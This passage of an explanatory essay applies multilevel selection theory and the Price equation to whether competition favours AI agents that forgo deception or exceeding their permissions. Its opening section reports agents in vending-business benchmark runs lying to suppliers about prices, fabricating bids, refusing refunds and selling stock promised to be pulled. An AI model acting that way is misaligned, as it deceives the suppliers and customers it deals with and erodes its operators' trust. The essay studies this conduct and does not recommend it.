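# Whether competition among AI agents, firms and states favours constrained agents

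## Selection within groups and between groups

Multilevel selection, a theory from evolutionary biology, deals with traits that affect competition both within groups and between them. The usual puzzle is a trait that puts an individual at a disadvantage but helps its group. Individuals without the trait outcompete members of their group who have it, but groups where the trait is common outcompete groups where it is rare. The trait spreads if the effect between groups is larger, and declines if the effect within groups is larger.

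An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks, such as ordering stock or writing software, with little supervision. It can have a trait of this sort. A constrained agent reliably forgoes some profitable actions, such as deception, collusion or exceeding its permissions, while an unconstrained agent takes them whenever they serve its goal.

### Two purchasing agents

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. The model's score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. After its supplier refused a discount, the model told a competing supplier that it was already paying the prices it had requested, including $1.00 for a soda.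 The new supplier matched the false quote, which was about a quarter below what the model was actually paying.

Suppose a firm runs two equally skilled purchasing agents, one that lies in emails to suppliers to get lower prices and one that will not. The purchasing manager sees the invoices but not the emails. The lying agent's invoices are lower, so the manager gives it more of the orders and perhaps starts a few more copies of it. This is within-group selection. The group is the firm's own agents, and lying becomes more common among them because the agents that lie expand faster than those that don't.

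In Andon Labs' runs, agents were dishonest with customers as well as suppliers. Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to pull. Customers treated like that may take their business to a rival, and a firm that loses customers needs fewer agents of either kind. If the rival's agents are mostly constrained, constrained agents become more common overall, even though they were losing orders inside the first firm. This is between-group selection, with firms as the groups. A trait can become more common overall while losing ground inside every firm, because firms with more of it grow faster.

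Developers seem to expect that some buyers will pay for restraint. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra calls it the company's "most aligned model" and offers this as a reason to delegate work to it. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol running without production safeguards. The launch page is stronger evidence of what OpenAI thinks will sell than of what buyers do.

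The vending-machine leaderboard cannot show how honesty affects profit, because the models differ in skill as well as in honesty. Claude Opus 5 set a record balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported. Astra then beat it with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught Astra in a lie. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 lied and made only $9,235. Astra also took no part in the games in which Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 competed at the same location, and all three of those models lied to suppliers. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so a buyer who chooses the cheaper of the two also gets the one that lied.

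### What natural selection requires

Natural selection does not require genes. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions that any population might meet: its members differ (variation), those differences lead some to survive and multiply more than others (differing success), and descendants resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference (inheritance). If any one condition is missing, selection stops. For example, competition among purchasing agents could run for decades without changing their average honesty if all were equally honest, if honesty had no bearing on which agents got the orders, or if each new model's honesty had nothing to do with its predecessor's.

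AI models plausibly meet all three conditions. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) matches each condition to a routine practice. Inheritance occurs when developers start a new model from an older one's saved parameters, or reuse its data and architecture. Variation occurs when they mix in new data or fine-tune towards new objectives. Models with high benchmark scores attract more use and funding, and so leave more descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another line of descent, distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. It also stipulates that deployment success depends on the performance of the whole trained model. On that assumption, honesty spreads or fades together with skill, speed and cost, which is the general form of the point about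 GPT-6 Sol's fees.

Selection among AI agents differs from biological selection because a developer can carry a model's learned improvements into its successors, whereas an animal does not pass on what it learned during its life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the older theory that organisms inherit acquired characteristics. It is also less obvious what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies* treats the trained model and its lineage as the individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses the running instance, whose revenue and attention can support further instances. It treats instances as independent, which it acknowledges is an approximation when several of them act together. The choice matters because a developer can change a million instances overnight with one update. In either case, fitness is how much a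 type of agent or a group expands from one period to the next, which can be measured by the number of running copies or the share of deployed work.

People do most of the selecting among AI systems, so the process is more like selective breeding than natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Developers choose which model to build on, buyers choose which to run, and regulators can ban a model.

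Training is a different process from selection, though the two are easily confused. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, shapes a single model, much as growth shapes a single organism. Selection in Lewontin's sense starts afterwards, when people copy, modify or discard the finished models. Selection also requires more than competition. Two agents may compete hard for a contract, but no selection occurs if nobody copies the winner or drops the loser and neither agent adapts.

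The way people evaluate agents affects which traits selection favours. If they judge agents relative to one another, or have them compete for a fixed resource, one agent's gain is another's loss, and aggression or deception can help an agent succeed where it would not if each agent had to meet an absolute standard. Biologists suspect that this kind of competition helped to produce vengefulness and dishonesty in humans. In AI, selection may not favour a disposition until agents are capable of acting on it effectively. A model that cannot lie convincingly gains nothing by trying, so the good conduct of weak models is poor evidence of how selection will affect strong ones. Selection among AI agents can also be fast, because an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions, or copy them to thousands of other agents, in a small fraction of an animal generation.

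### The dispute over group selection

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin described selection both within and between tribes. He wrote that a man ready to die rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his nature, so such courage should become less common within a tribe. But a tribe with many members willing to help one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes, and Darwin considered this natural selection too.

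For a long time, biologists freely explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made this an explicit theory, arguing that animals restrain their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. George Williams answered in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that selection favours whoever leaves more offspring than the others in the same group. An unrestrained breeder among restrained ones leaves more young, which inherit the habit. The others' restraint may preserve the food supply, but the unrestrained breeder eats from it too, so restraint earns no advantage within the group. Williams concluded that biologists should not invoke selection among groups where selection among individuals would explain the same facts. John Maynard Smith's models from the same years suggested that group selection would need special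 conditions, such as small groups, little migration and frequent extinction of whole groups.

A change in an average does not by itself show whether selection acted within groups or between them. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, adapts an example from Williams to illustrate this. Suppose fossils show horses growing larger over time. Larger horses may beat smaller ones within most species. Or smaller horses may win within each species, while average size rises because the species with the largest horses outlasts the others. The fossils would fit either explanation. Likewise, a rising share of honest purchasing agents would not show whether honesty was winning inside firms or honest firms were displacing the rest.

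By then many biologists preferred kin selection, the explanation William Hamilton proposed in 1964. Under kin selection, a gene for helping relatives can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene.

George Price introduced what is now called the Price equation in two papers, published in 1970 and 1972. The equation is an identity that splits the change in a trait's average into selection and changes in transmission. It can be applied at each level, so that selection within groups and selection between groups are separate terms in one sum. This let biologists ask how large each term was in a given case, instead of whether group selection was real.

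The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived group selection on this basis from the 1990s. They defined a group as a set of individuals who affect one another's success, even if the group doesn't reproduce as a unit or last long. They did not claim that traits evolve for the good of the species. A breeding experiment by William Muir shows how much the level of selection can matter. Breeding from the best individual layers had produced hens so aggressive that, after six generations, many died in attacks. A hen can outlay her cagemates by being productive or by suppressing their laying, and selecting individual birds rewards both. When Muir bred from the best cages instead, the violence fell. A developer who ranks AI agents by individual earnings can likewise reward agents that succeed by suppressing others.

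In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that standard kin-selection theory explained too little, and 137 biologists signed a reply saying that the three had misunderstood it. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether kin selection and multilevel selection are rival explanations at all. Frank holds that in the simplest model they are the same explanation in different words. In that model, rapacious individuals outcompete prudent neighbours on the same patch, but prudent patches outproduce rapacious ones, and the balance depends on how closely the members of a patch resemble one another. Kin selectionists call that resemblance relatedness, while group selectionists describe the same number as the fraction of all variation that lies between groups.

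Frank argues that local competition often dominates competition between distant groups because it happens much more often. The reasoning extends fairly naturally to firms, since a purchasing agent can win or lose an order every day, while firms fail less often. This is only a tendency, and Frank also describes conditions that strengthen selection between groups.

Others resist merging the approaches. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of the models, of which 68 took a position on whether the approaches are equivalent. Of these, 12 said yes without qualification, 3 said no, 14 accepted that the mathematics matches but denied that the explanations do, and 39 gave a mixed answer or said that it depends on the case. One of the two authors did all the coding, so the exact counts deserve some caution, but most of the answers were clearly qualified.

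Their review also warns that the between-group term of the Price equation does not by itself reveal a cause at the level of the group, which matters when applying the equation to AI. If one firm happens to have bought more capable agents than its rival and grows faster as a result, the equation will show selection between firms, even if no agent's success depends on its colleagues and all the causes lie in individual agents. An observer also needs to know how the difference in growth came about, which the equation cannot show. Martins and Nomura further distinguish between counting individuals with the trait in a population divided into groups and counting the groups themselves as they persist, split and die out. The number of constrained agents at work is a count of individuals, and it can rise while the number of firms stays the same.

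### Groups that copy one another

Practices can spread between groups through imitation, so the fact that firms and countries rarely die out limits selection between them less than it might seem. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson did much to develop this idea, known as cultural group selection. Groups differ in their practices, some visibly prosper, and others imitate them. For example, a firm that sees a rival win contracts with audited, constrained agents can replace its old practice with the same agents and audits within weeks.

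*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes cultural selection as some traits becoming more common while others fade, and notes that humans also select among AI algorithms. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates imitation among individual users instead of firms. Each of its 512 simulated users runs an AI assistant, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. Users can tell each other which model they run, what general attitude they asked it to take and roughly how satisfied they are. They cannot share the strategy their assistant follows, because they usually do not know it.

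An imitator sees a rival's success and a few outward features, but often cannot see the conduct behind them. A firm that copies a prosperous rival may adopt its honest agents, or may adopt a lying one in the belief that it is just good at bargaining. Imitation can therefore spread either kind of agent from group to group. It also makes the groups more alike, which leaves less variation between them for later selection to act on.

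Applied to AI, the theory supports two opposing predictions. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour unconstrained agents, because they win business from constrained ones wherever the two compete directly. The other prediction is that competition will favour constrained agents, because the firms and countries that use them gain trust or avoid penalties or disasters, and so expand at the expense of others or are copied by them.

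## Defining the groups and splitting the change

Both predictions concern the share of agents that are constrained, so testing them requires counting agents. An analyst must first decide which constraint to track, whether to count instances or models, how to measure fitness, and how to divide the agents into groups. Different choices can give opposite answers from the same data.

### What to count

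"Constrained" covers several habits that need not go together. A purchasing agent might never lie to a supplier and still open files without permission. The two habits may affect the firm differently, so it is better to track one constraint at a time. Each agent can be given an all-or-nothing or graded score for that constraint. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, points out that if individuals with a trait score 1 and the rest score 0, the average score equals the share with the trait. A graded score might be the fraction of tests in which an agent obeys the constraint.

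The next choice is whether the unit that multiplies is a running instance, a model, or the line of models that a developer keeps deploying. Suppose a firm runs 900 copies of one constrained model and ten copies each of ten unconstrained models. Then 90% of its instances are constrained, but only one of its eleven models is.

Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, argues for defining the group as a lineage, or line of models. The lineage persists, holds a budget, and decides how many temporary instances to run and of which kinds. Computing capacity then moves towards the lineages that earn the most per unit of computing power. On these assumptions, types of agent that always earn less than some alternative die out. This account fits a future in which AI systems manage their own replication better than it fits the present, when developers and buyers mostly decide how many copies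 to run.

Lineages are a suitable unit for studying whether restraint survives from one model generation to the next, while instances are suited to studying which agents win orders in a given month. The choice of unit also changes what counts as selection. If the unit is the instance, an update that stops every copy of a model from lying is a change in transmission, not selection, because the new copies differ from the ones they replaced and no agent has outcompeted another.

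Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, distinguishes performance, which is how well an agent or team does its task, from fitness, which is whether it expands. A very profitable agent has low fitness if nobody deploys more of it, perhaps because it is hard to integrate into existing work or because managers worry about depending on it. Harré suggests measuring an AI agent's fitness by how often an organisation deploys it, how much computing power it receives and how many users adopt it. Counting copies can mislead, because a slow agent needs more copies to do the same work. Measuring the agent's share of deployed work avoids this problem.

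The split also depends on the length of the period. In one week a firm might decide thousands of times which agent gets the next order and lose no customers. An analyst with only that week's data would find selection inside the firm and almost none between firms, even if the firm was about to lose its largest contract because of dishonesty.

Sober and Wilson define a group by its members' effects on one another's success, so the group can differ from one trait to another. If the trait is lying to suppliers, the group might be a single firm's agents, which all do worse if suppliers stop trusting the firm. If the trait is a constraint that prevents a disaster and the national ban that would follow, the group might be every agent in the country. Okasha notes that the arithmetic works just as well for groups that an investigator made up. An analyst therefore has to justify the groups by showing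 how their members affect one another.

It is worth checking at this stage whether the trait varies within groups. If every agent in a firm is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, any selection on the trait must be between firms.

### More agents or more groups

A group can succeed by gaining members or by producing more groups. Biologists call selection measured by the number of members multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), and selection measured by the number of offspring groups multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). For example, one firm might grow from 100 agents to 1,000, while another splits its 100 agents into three new firms that each grow to 50. The first firm does better by MLS1, because its agents have increased tenfold and the second firm's have only increased to 150. The second does better by MLS2, because it has become three firms while the first is still one.

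Whether competition favours constrained agents is an MLS1 question. Whether it favours firms that use them, counted as firms, is an MLS2 question.

Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, argues that counting the members a group leaves and counting the new groups it leaves are usually two views of a single process. If groups cannot grow beyond some size, the only way to keep adding members is to form new groups, so in the long run the type that leaves the most members also leaves the most groups. The exception is groups that can grow without limit. One type might then leave two offspring groups and triple its members each generation, while another leaves three groups and doubles its members. Bourrat thinks few biological groups are like this, though species may be. Firms that run AI agents may well be another example, since a firm can keep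 adding agents for as long as it can pay for the computing power. The number of firms would then be a poor guide to the number of constrained agents.

### Deriving the Price equation

The equation uses covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. To calculate it, we subtract the average trait from each agent's trait and the average fitness from its fitness, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all agents. The covariance is positive if constrained agents leave more copies than unconstrained ones and negative if they leave fewer. It also equals the average of trait times fitness, minus the average trait times the average fitness, and we use this form in the derivation.

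Let z be 1 for a constrained agent and 0 for an unconstrained one. Let w be the number of copies that the agent leaves in the next round, counting itself if it is still running. Write p for the average of z, which is the constrained share, and W for the average of w. If there are N agents now, there will be N × W in the next round. If every copy keeps the trait of its original, the number of constrained agents in the next round is N times the average of w × z. Dividing by the total gives the new share:

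new p = average(w × z) / W

Subtracting the old share and multiplying through by W gives the Price equation for one level:

W × Δp = average(w × z) − W × p = Cov(w, z)

Here Δp is the change in the constrained share. If copies can differ from their originals, let d be the difference between the average trait of an agent's copies and the agent's own trait. The equation then gains a term for transmission:

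W × Δp = Cov(w, z) + average(w × d)

Nothing in the derivation requires the individuals to be agents, so whole groups can take their place. Let pₖ be the constrained share in group k, and Wₖ the average number of copies left by its agents. A group's share can itself change from one round to the next, and this change, Δpₖ, takes the place of d:

W × Δp = Cov(Wₖ, pₖ) + average(Wₖ × Δpₖ)

The product Wₖ × Δpₖ is the left-hand side of the one-level equation for group k. With faithful copying, it therefore equals the covariance of w and z among that group's own agents. Substituting it gives the equation for two levels:

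W × Δp = Cov(Wₖ, pₖ) + average[Covₖ(w, z)]

The first term on the right is between-group selection, and the second is within-group selection. Each group counts in proportion to its number of agents. Unfaithful copying adds the same transmission term as before, average(w × d), taken over all agents.

### Two markets

Suppose market A starts with 80 constrained and 20 unconstrained agents, while market B starts with 20 constrained and 80 unconstrained. Customers in A have learned to trust agents and give them more work, so agents of both kinds multiply faster there. In A, each constrained agent leaves 1.4 copies and each unconstrained agent 1.5. In B, the figures are 0.9 and 1.0. Being constrained reduces the number of copies an agent leaves by 0.1 in either market.

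| | Constrained | Unconstrained | Constrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Market A, after | 112 | 30 | 78.9% |
| Market B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Market B, after | 18 | 80 | 18.4% |
| Both markets, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both markets, after | 130 | 110 | 54.2% |

The constrained share falls in each market but rises overall because market A, where most agents are constrained, grows from 50% to 59% of all agents. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

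The Price equation splits the change in the constrained share into a between-group term and a within-group term. The average agent leaves 1.42 copies in market A and 0.98 in market B, so mean fitness is 1.2, and each market lies 0.22 from that mean. The constrained shares, 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, each lie 0.3 from their mean of 0.5. Market A has both the higher fitness and the higher constrained share, so the between-group term is positive, at 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.066. The within-group term is the covariance inside each market, which is the same in both. It equals the share of constrained agents times the share of unconstrained agents times the difference in their fitness, or 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.016. The two terms add up to 0.05, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.2 gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points in the constrained share.

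The choice of groups changes the split but not the total. If an analyst treats all 200 agents as one market, the between-group term is zero and the within-group term becomes +0.05. Constrained agents then seem to be winning within the market, although they lose to unconstrained agents wherever the two actually compete.

Occasional failures in copying could also cancel the gain. If one in thirteen of the constrained agents' copies lost its constraint, perhaps because an operator rewrote its instructions, 120 of the 240 agents would be constrained, so the overall share would still be 50%. The transmission term would be −0.05, offsetting the selection term.

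### Repeating the round

One good round for constrained agents says little about where their share is heading. Running the example again and again at the same rates gives these results:

| Rounds completed | Constrained share overall | Constrained share in A | Constrained share in B | A's share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 78.9% | 18.4% | 59.2% |
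| 7 | 66.9% | 71.2% | 10.7% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 50.1% | 50.2% | 2.9% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.0% | nearly 100% |

The overall share peaks near 67% after seven rounds, returns to about 50% by round 20, and then keeps falling. Someone who saw only the first seven rounds would conclude that competition favours constrained agents, but would conclude the opposite from the later rounds alone.

Selection between the markets reduces the difference that drives it. By round 7, market A contains 93% of all agents and has few left to displace. In round 8, the between-group term has fallen to 0.017, while the within-group term is −0.020, slightly larger in magnitude than at the start. Unconstrained agents have gained share inside A in every round. Mixing between the markets would reduce the difference faster. The constrained agents' share could stop declining only if new differences kept arising,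 for example because new markets started with mostly constrained agents, or if being constrained no longer reduced the number of copies an agent makes.

The fixed rates are a simplification. If customers' trust follows the current share of constrained agents, market A should grow more slowly as that share falls. If the number of copies left by either type varies linearly with the constrained share, on a line through the same starting rates, the overall constrained share still peaks at about 67% after seven rounds. But market A starts to shrink once fewer than about 23% of its agents are constrained, while the unconstrained agents' share of it keeps rising.

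### The general condition

A covariance equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is how much fitness changes per unit of the trait, and the variance is how widely the trait is spread around its average. Rewriting both terms of the Price equation in this way gives the condition for constrained agents to gain overall in a round, assuming faithful copying and the same individual cost in every group:

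group's gain per unit of the trait × between-group variance > individual cost × within-group variance

Average fitness is 0.44 higher in the market with a constrained share of 0.8 than in the one with a share of 0.2, a gain of 0.73 per unit of constrained share. This gain already subtracts what constrained agents lose by being constrained. The between-group variance is 0.09 and the within-group variance is 0.16, so the left side is 0.73 × 0.09 = 0.066 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, the same figures as before. The between-group share of variance is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 36%. After seven rounds it has fallen to 11%, which is why the right side becomes larger than the left.

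Biologists have applied the two-level equation to measured data from bacteria. Some *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells secrete a lubricant that lets the whole colony spread over a surface, and cells that make none can still use it. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) calculated the outcome from how the share of producers changes inside a colony, how colony growth depends on that share, and how producers are spread across colonies. They measured the first two by mixing producers and non-producers in different proportions and letting them compete for 24 hours. They varied the third in simulations and by resampling their data.

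Producers' share fell in every mixed colony, but colonies with more producers grew larger. When producers made up half of the overall population, their overall share rose only if relatedness was above about 0.53. Relatedness equals the between-group share of variance, which was 36% in the two markets, so these bacteria needed more segregation than the markets had. Producers needed relatedness of about 0.84 to take over the whole population, because colonies gained little from additional producers once half their cells were producers. Trust in a market might level off in a similar way if customers are satisfied once most agents are honest. The group's gain per unit would then shrink as constrained agents became common.

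Simulations by de Vargas Roditi and colleagues also suggest that the kind of benefit matters. They compared spreading, which gives a colony access to more food, with a cooperative trait that only speeds up growth. When colonies had time to reach their maximum size, the growth trait lost at every level of relatedness, while spreading could still win. By analogy, constraints that help a firm fill a fixed market sooner would give it a temporary advantage, and constraints that bring in customers who would otherwise avoid AI agents could give it a lasting one.

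### Separate terms for people and agents

Firms contain people as well as AI agents, and success for one may depend on the other. Harré extends the Price equation to cover both. The between-group term stays, and the within-group term becomes four:

- the covariance between people's fitness and people's performance
- the covariance between AI agents' fitness and AI agents' performance
- the covariance between people's fitness and AI agents' performance
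- the covariance between AI agents' fitness and people's performance

The last two are the cross terms. Harré interprets a positive covariance between people's fitness and agents' performance as a sign that successful employees get better AI tools or use them more skilfully. A similar question for restraint is whether managers who use constrained agents win more promotions, which would matter because promoted managers choose more of the firm's agents.

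It is less clear that the cross terms belong in the equation. Suppose a firm has two people and two AI agents. One person and one agent each have a performance of 1, and the other two have 0. Both people stay on, so each has a fitness of 1, while the better agent leaves three copies and the other leaves one. If all four are counted as individuals, the ordinary Price equation gives 0.25 for mean fitness times the change in average performance, which matches a direct count. Harré's version gives 1.0 if the better agent works with the better person, 0 if it works with the other person, and 0.5 if everyone works with everyone equally. But the direct count is 0.25 in all three cases, because the numbers of copies are the same.

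The extended equation is exact if each individual is a pair of one person and one agent, and we add up the pair's fitness and, separately, their performance. Multiplying out the covariance of the two sums gives Harré's four terms. Treating pairs as individuals could suit a workplace where people and agents succeed or fail as fixed teams. The ordinary equation, applied to agents alone, is enough to track the share of agents that are constrained, and the cross terms are better treated as possible explanations of why some agents leave more copies.

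Harré has not measured these terms either. He suggests proxies, such as promotion rates for people and deployment rates for agents, and a way to give more weight to pairs that work together often. His case studies, which include high-speed trading firms and an Amazon shift-scheduling system, are qualitative. He lists as an open question how to measure the cross terms with real organisational data.

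### Accounting, forecasts and causes

The Price equation describes a change that has already happened or that someone has assumed. It takes the number of copies each agent leaves as an input, so it cannot predict that number. This round's covariances also do not determine the next round's. The forecast in the 30-round table therefore rests on an extra assumption about how fast each type multiplies in every round, and it is only as accurate as that assumption. Frank makes a similar distinction between explaining which forces oppose each other and calculating how a population will change over time.

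The Price equation also does not identify causes, as Martins and Nomura warn about its between-group term. For example, suppose constrained agents leave 1.5 copies each and unconstrained agents leave 1.0, whichever market they are in. Market A still grows faster because it started with more constrained agents. The equation gives 0.045 for between-group selection and 0.08 for within-group selection, even though an agent's market has no effect on how many copies it leaves.

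Contextual analysis, a method that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, handles this case. It uses regression to estimate how an agent's fitness depends on its own trait and on the average trait of its group, holding the other constant in each case. Multiplying each effect by the corresponding variance gives the individual and group parts of the change. When the market makes no difference, the group effect is zero, and the method attributes the whole 0.125 to individual selection.

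In the original two markets, contextual analysis gives −0.025 for individual selection and +0.075 for group selection, while the Price equation gives −0.016 and +0.066. Both pairs add up to 0.05. They differ because being constrained puts an agent at a disadvantage, and Market A has more constrained agents, which slightly slows its growth. The Price equation subtracts that loss from the between-group term, while contextual analysis counts it as individual selection. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, shows that the two approaches share mathematical components, so much of the disagreement is about which components to call group selection.

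Contextual analysis has trouble when every group grows by the same amount, because it can still show group selection. Okasha gives an example with five groups of ten organisms, in which each group leaves exactly 20 offspring. Large organisms take more of their group's food, so small ones decline from 50% of the population to 29%. Under the Price equation, the whole change of −0.21 is due to selection within groups. Contextual analysis gives −0.35 for individual selection and +0.14 for group selection, because any organism does better among small neighbours. If each department of a firm had a fixed allowance of computing power, an agent would likewise do better among restrained colleagues that left more of it unused. Contextual analysis would then show group selection, although no department was growing at another's expense.

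Okasha nevertheless prefers contextual analysis, because he thinks a group's effect on its members matters more than a difference in growth between groups. In his later book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, he concludes that no formula can separate the causes correctly in every MLS1 case, and that the answer depends partly on the biology. For AI agents, this means finding out how customers, managers and regulators respond to the agents' conduct.

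Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, raises a different objection, which applies to both the Price equation and contextual analysis. If these methods measured separate forces, it should be possible to change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. To test this, Bourrat took two groups of two individuals and lowered one individual's trait value while keeping everyone's number of offspring the same. Under contextual analysis, the strength of individual selection fell from 0.25 to 0.15, while that of group selection rose from 0.25 to 0.85. Both strengths also changed under the Price equation. Changing one member's trait also changes the group's average, so neither method gives two strengths that can vary independently.

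Bourrat's alternative is to measure each individual's trait in isolation and then again inside its group. The isolated score is the individual's part, and any difference between the two scores is the group's part. This is difficult with living cells, but an operator can run a copy of an AI agent alone in a test environment. If a purchasing agent is honest in 95% of tests by itself and in 80% when it works alongside agents that lie, the 15-point drop is the group's part. But a purchasing agent cannot buy anything without suppliers, so the tester has to decide whom it deals with when it is "alone".

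## How strong competition between groups has to be

A long-run forecast needs a model in which how agents treat one another determines how many copies each agent leaves. The model then tracks the groups until one type takes over or the mix of types stops changing. Many such models start from a simple game.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger benefit b. A defector gives nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c. A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so defectors multiply faster than cooperators in any group where everyone meets everyone. But a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

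A purchasing agent that refuses to lie to suppliers resembles a cooperator if it loses some work to colleagues that lie, but its honesty brings work to the firm's other agents, perhaps because suppliers offer better terms to a firm they trust. Many constraints do not put the agent at a disadvantage. A rule against something the agent never had any use for does not reduce the work it gets. If managers give more work to agents that stay within their permissions, the constraint helps the agent that has it, and c is negative. Selection within the firm then favours constrained agents too, so it does not conflict with selection between firms.

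The value of one agent's restraint can also depend on whether others show it. The mathematician Daniel Cooney (2019), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, adds a term d to what two cooperators earn from each other. It is positive if restraint is worth more when both sides practise it, and negative if the second agent's restraint adds little. In a group where the share of cooperators is x, a cooperator earns d × x − c more than a defector. What happens inside the group then depends on c and d:

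| Cost and synergy | Name of the game | Outcome inside a group |
|---|---|---|
| c positive, d below c | Prisoner's dilemma | Defectors take over |
| c positive, d above c | Stag hunt | Cooperators take over if their share starts above c/d, otherwise defectors do |
| c negative, d below c | Hawk-dove | Both types persist, with cooperators at c/d |
| c negative, d above c | Prisoner's delight | Cooperators take over |

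The donation game is the prisoner's dilemma with d = 0. It is the hard case for constrained agents, because their share shrinks in every mixed group and they depend entirely on competition between groups.

### Traulsen and Nowak's rule

In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak placed the donation game in a population of m groups, each with at most n members. The population changes in small steps:

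1. One individual reproduces, and its offspring joins the same group. Individuals that earn more from the other members of their group are more likely to reproduce.
2. If the group now exceeds its maximum size, a random member usually dies.
3. Occasionally the group splits instead. Its members divide at random into two groups, and a random group elsewhere disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m.

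Nobody moves between groups. Groups compete only through growth, since cooperative groups reproduce faster and so reach the size for splitting sooner.

Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours a lone cooperator if

b/c > 1 + n/m

Ten groups of ten need a ratio above 2, while five groups of 1,000 need one above 201. "Favours" here means only that the cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over the whole population than those of an individual with no advantage or disadvantage. In a population of 5,000, such a neutral individual has a 1 in 5,000 chance, so even a favoured cooperator's descendants will usually fail to take over.

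The rule assumes that groups rarely split and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. If splits are rare, each group has time to become all cooperators or all defectors before the next split. A lone cooperator's descendants must therefore first take over their own group by luck, despite a disadvantage, and that group must then displace the others, this time with an advantage. If selection is weak, these small effects add up. The disadvantage inside the group is (n − 1)c + b, with the extra b because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. The advantage between groups is (m − 1)(b − c). The advantage is larger when b/c exceeds 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to Traulsen and Nowak's rule if there are many groups. For five groups of 1,000, however, the required ratio is about 334, while their rule gives 201.

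Neither number is a forecast for five AI firms with 1,000 agents each. The model assumes weak selection, but selection among AI agents can be strong, since an operator can replace most of the losing type in a week. The model's groups become uniform before they expand, whereas firms expand while still running a mix of agents. The model also replaces individuals one at a time, which gives defectors many chances to spread in a group of 1,000. A firm that chooses one AI model for all its work changes 1,000 agents with one decision, so the relevant n is probably closer to the number of separate choices about which agent to use than to the number of running copies.

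The rule also fixes how strongly groups compete, because a group's growth is just the growth of its members. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, study a related model in which whole groups copy themselves, and payoffs can affect groups more strongly than individuals. If W is the ratio of the two strengths, cooperation in the donation game needs

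W > (n − 1)/(m − 2) × c/(b − c)

With c = 1 and b = 5, ten groups of ten need W above 0.28, and five groups of 1,000 need W above 83. So a few large groups can sustain cooperation at an ordinary benefit-to-cost ratio only if payoffs affect a group's success far more than an individual's. That could happen if, say, one scandal can bankrupt a firm while a lost order barely affects how many copies of an agent the firm runs.

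### Cooney's threshold

Traulsen and Nowak's rule gives the odds for a single newcomer. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) builds on an earlier model by Luo to follow a whole population of mixed groups. It lets both the number of groups and their size grow without limit, so chance averages out and an equation can describe how the fraction of groups with each share of cooperators changes over time.

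Two processes change that distribution. Within each group, the type with the higher payoff becomes more common, so in the donation game the share of cooperators falls at rate c × x × (1 − x). Groups also copy themselves, more often when their average payoff is higher, and each copy replaces a random group.

Cooperation survives in the long run if competition between groups, λ, exceeds a threshold:

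λ* = θ × [π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π_D(1) − π_C(1) is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator in a group where everyone else cooperates. In the donation game it is c.
- G(1) − G(0) is how much more the average member earns in a group of cooperators than in a group of defectors. In the donation game it is b − c.
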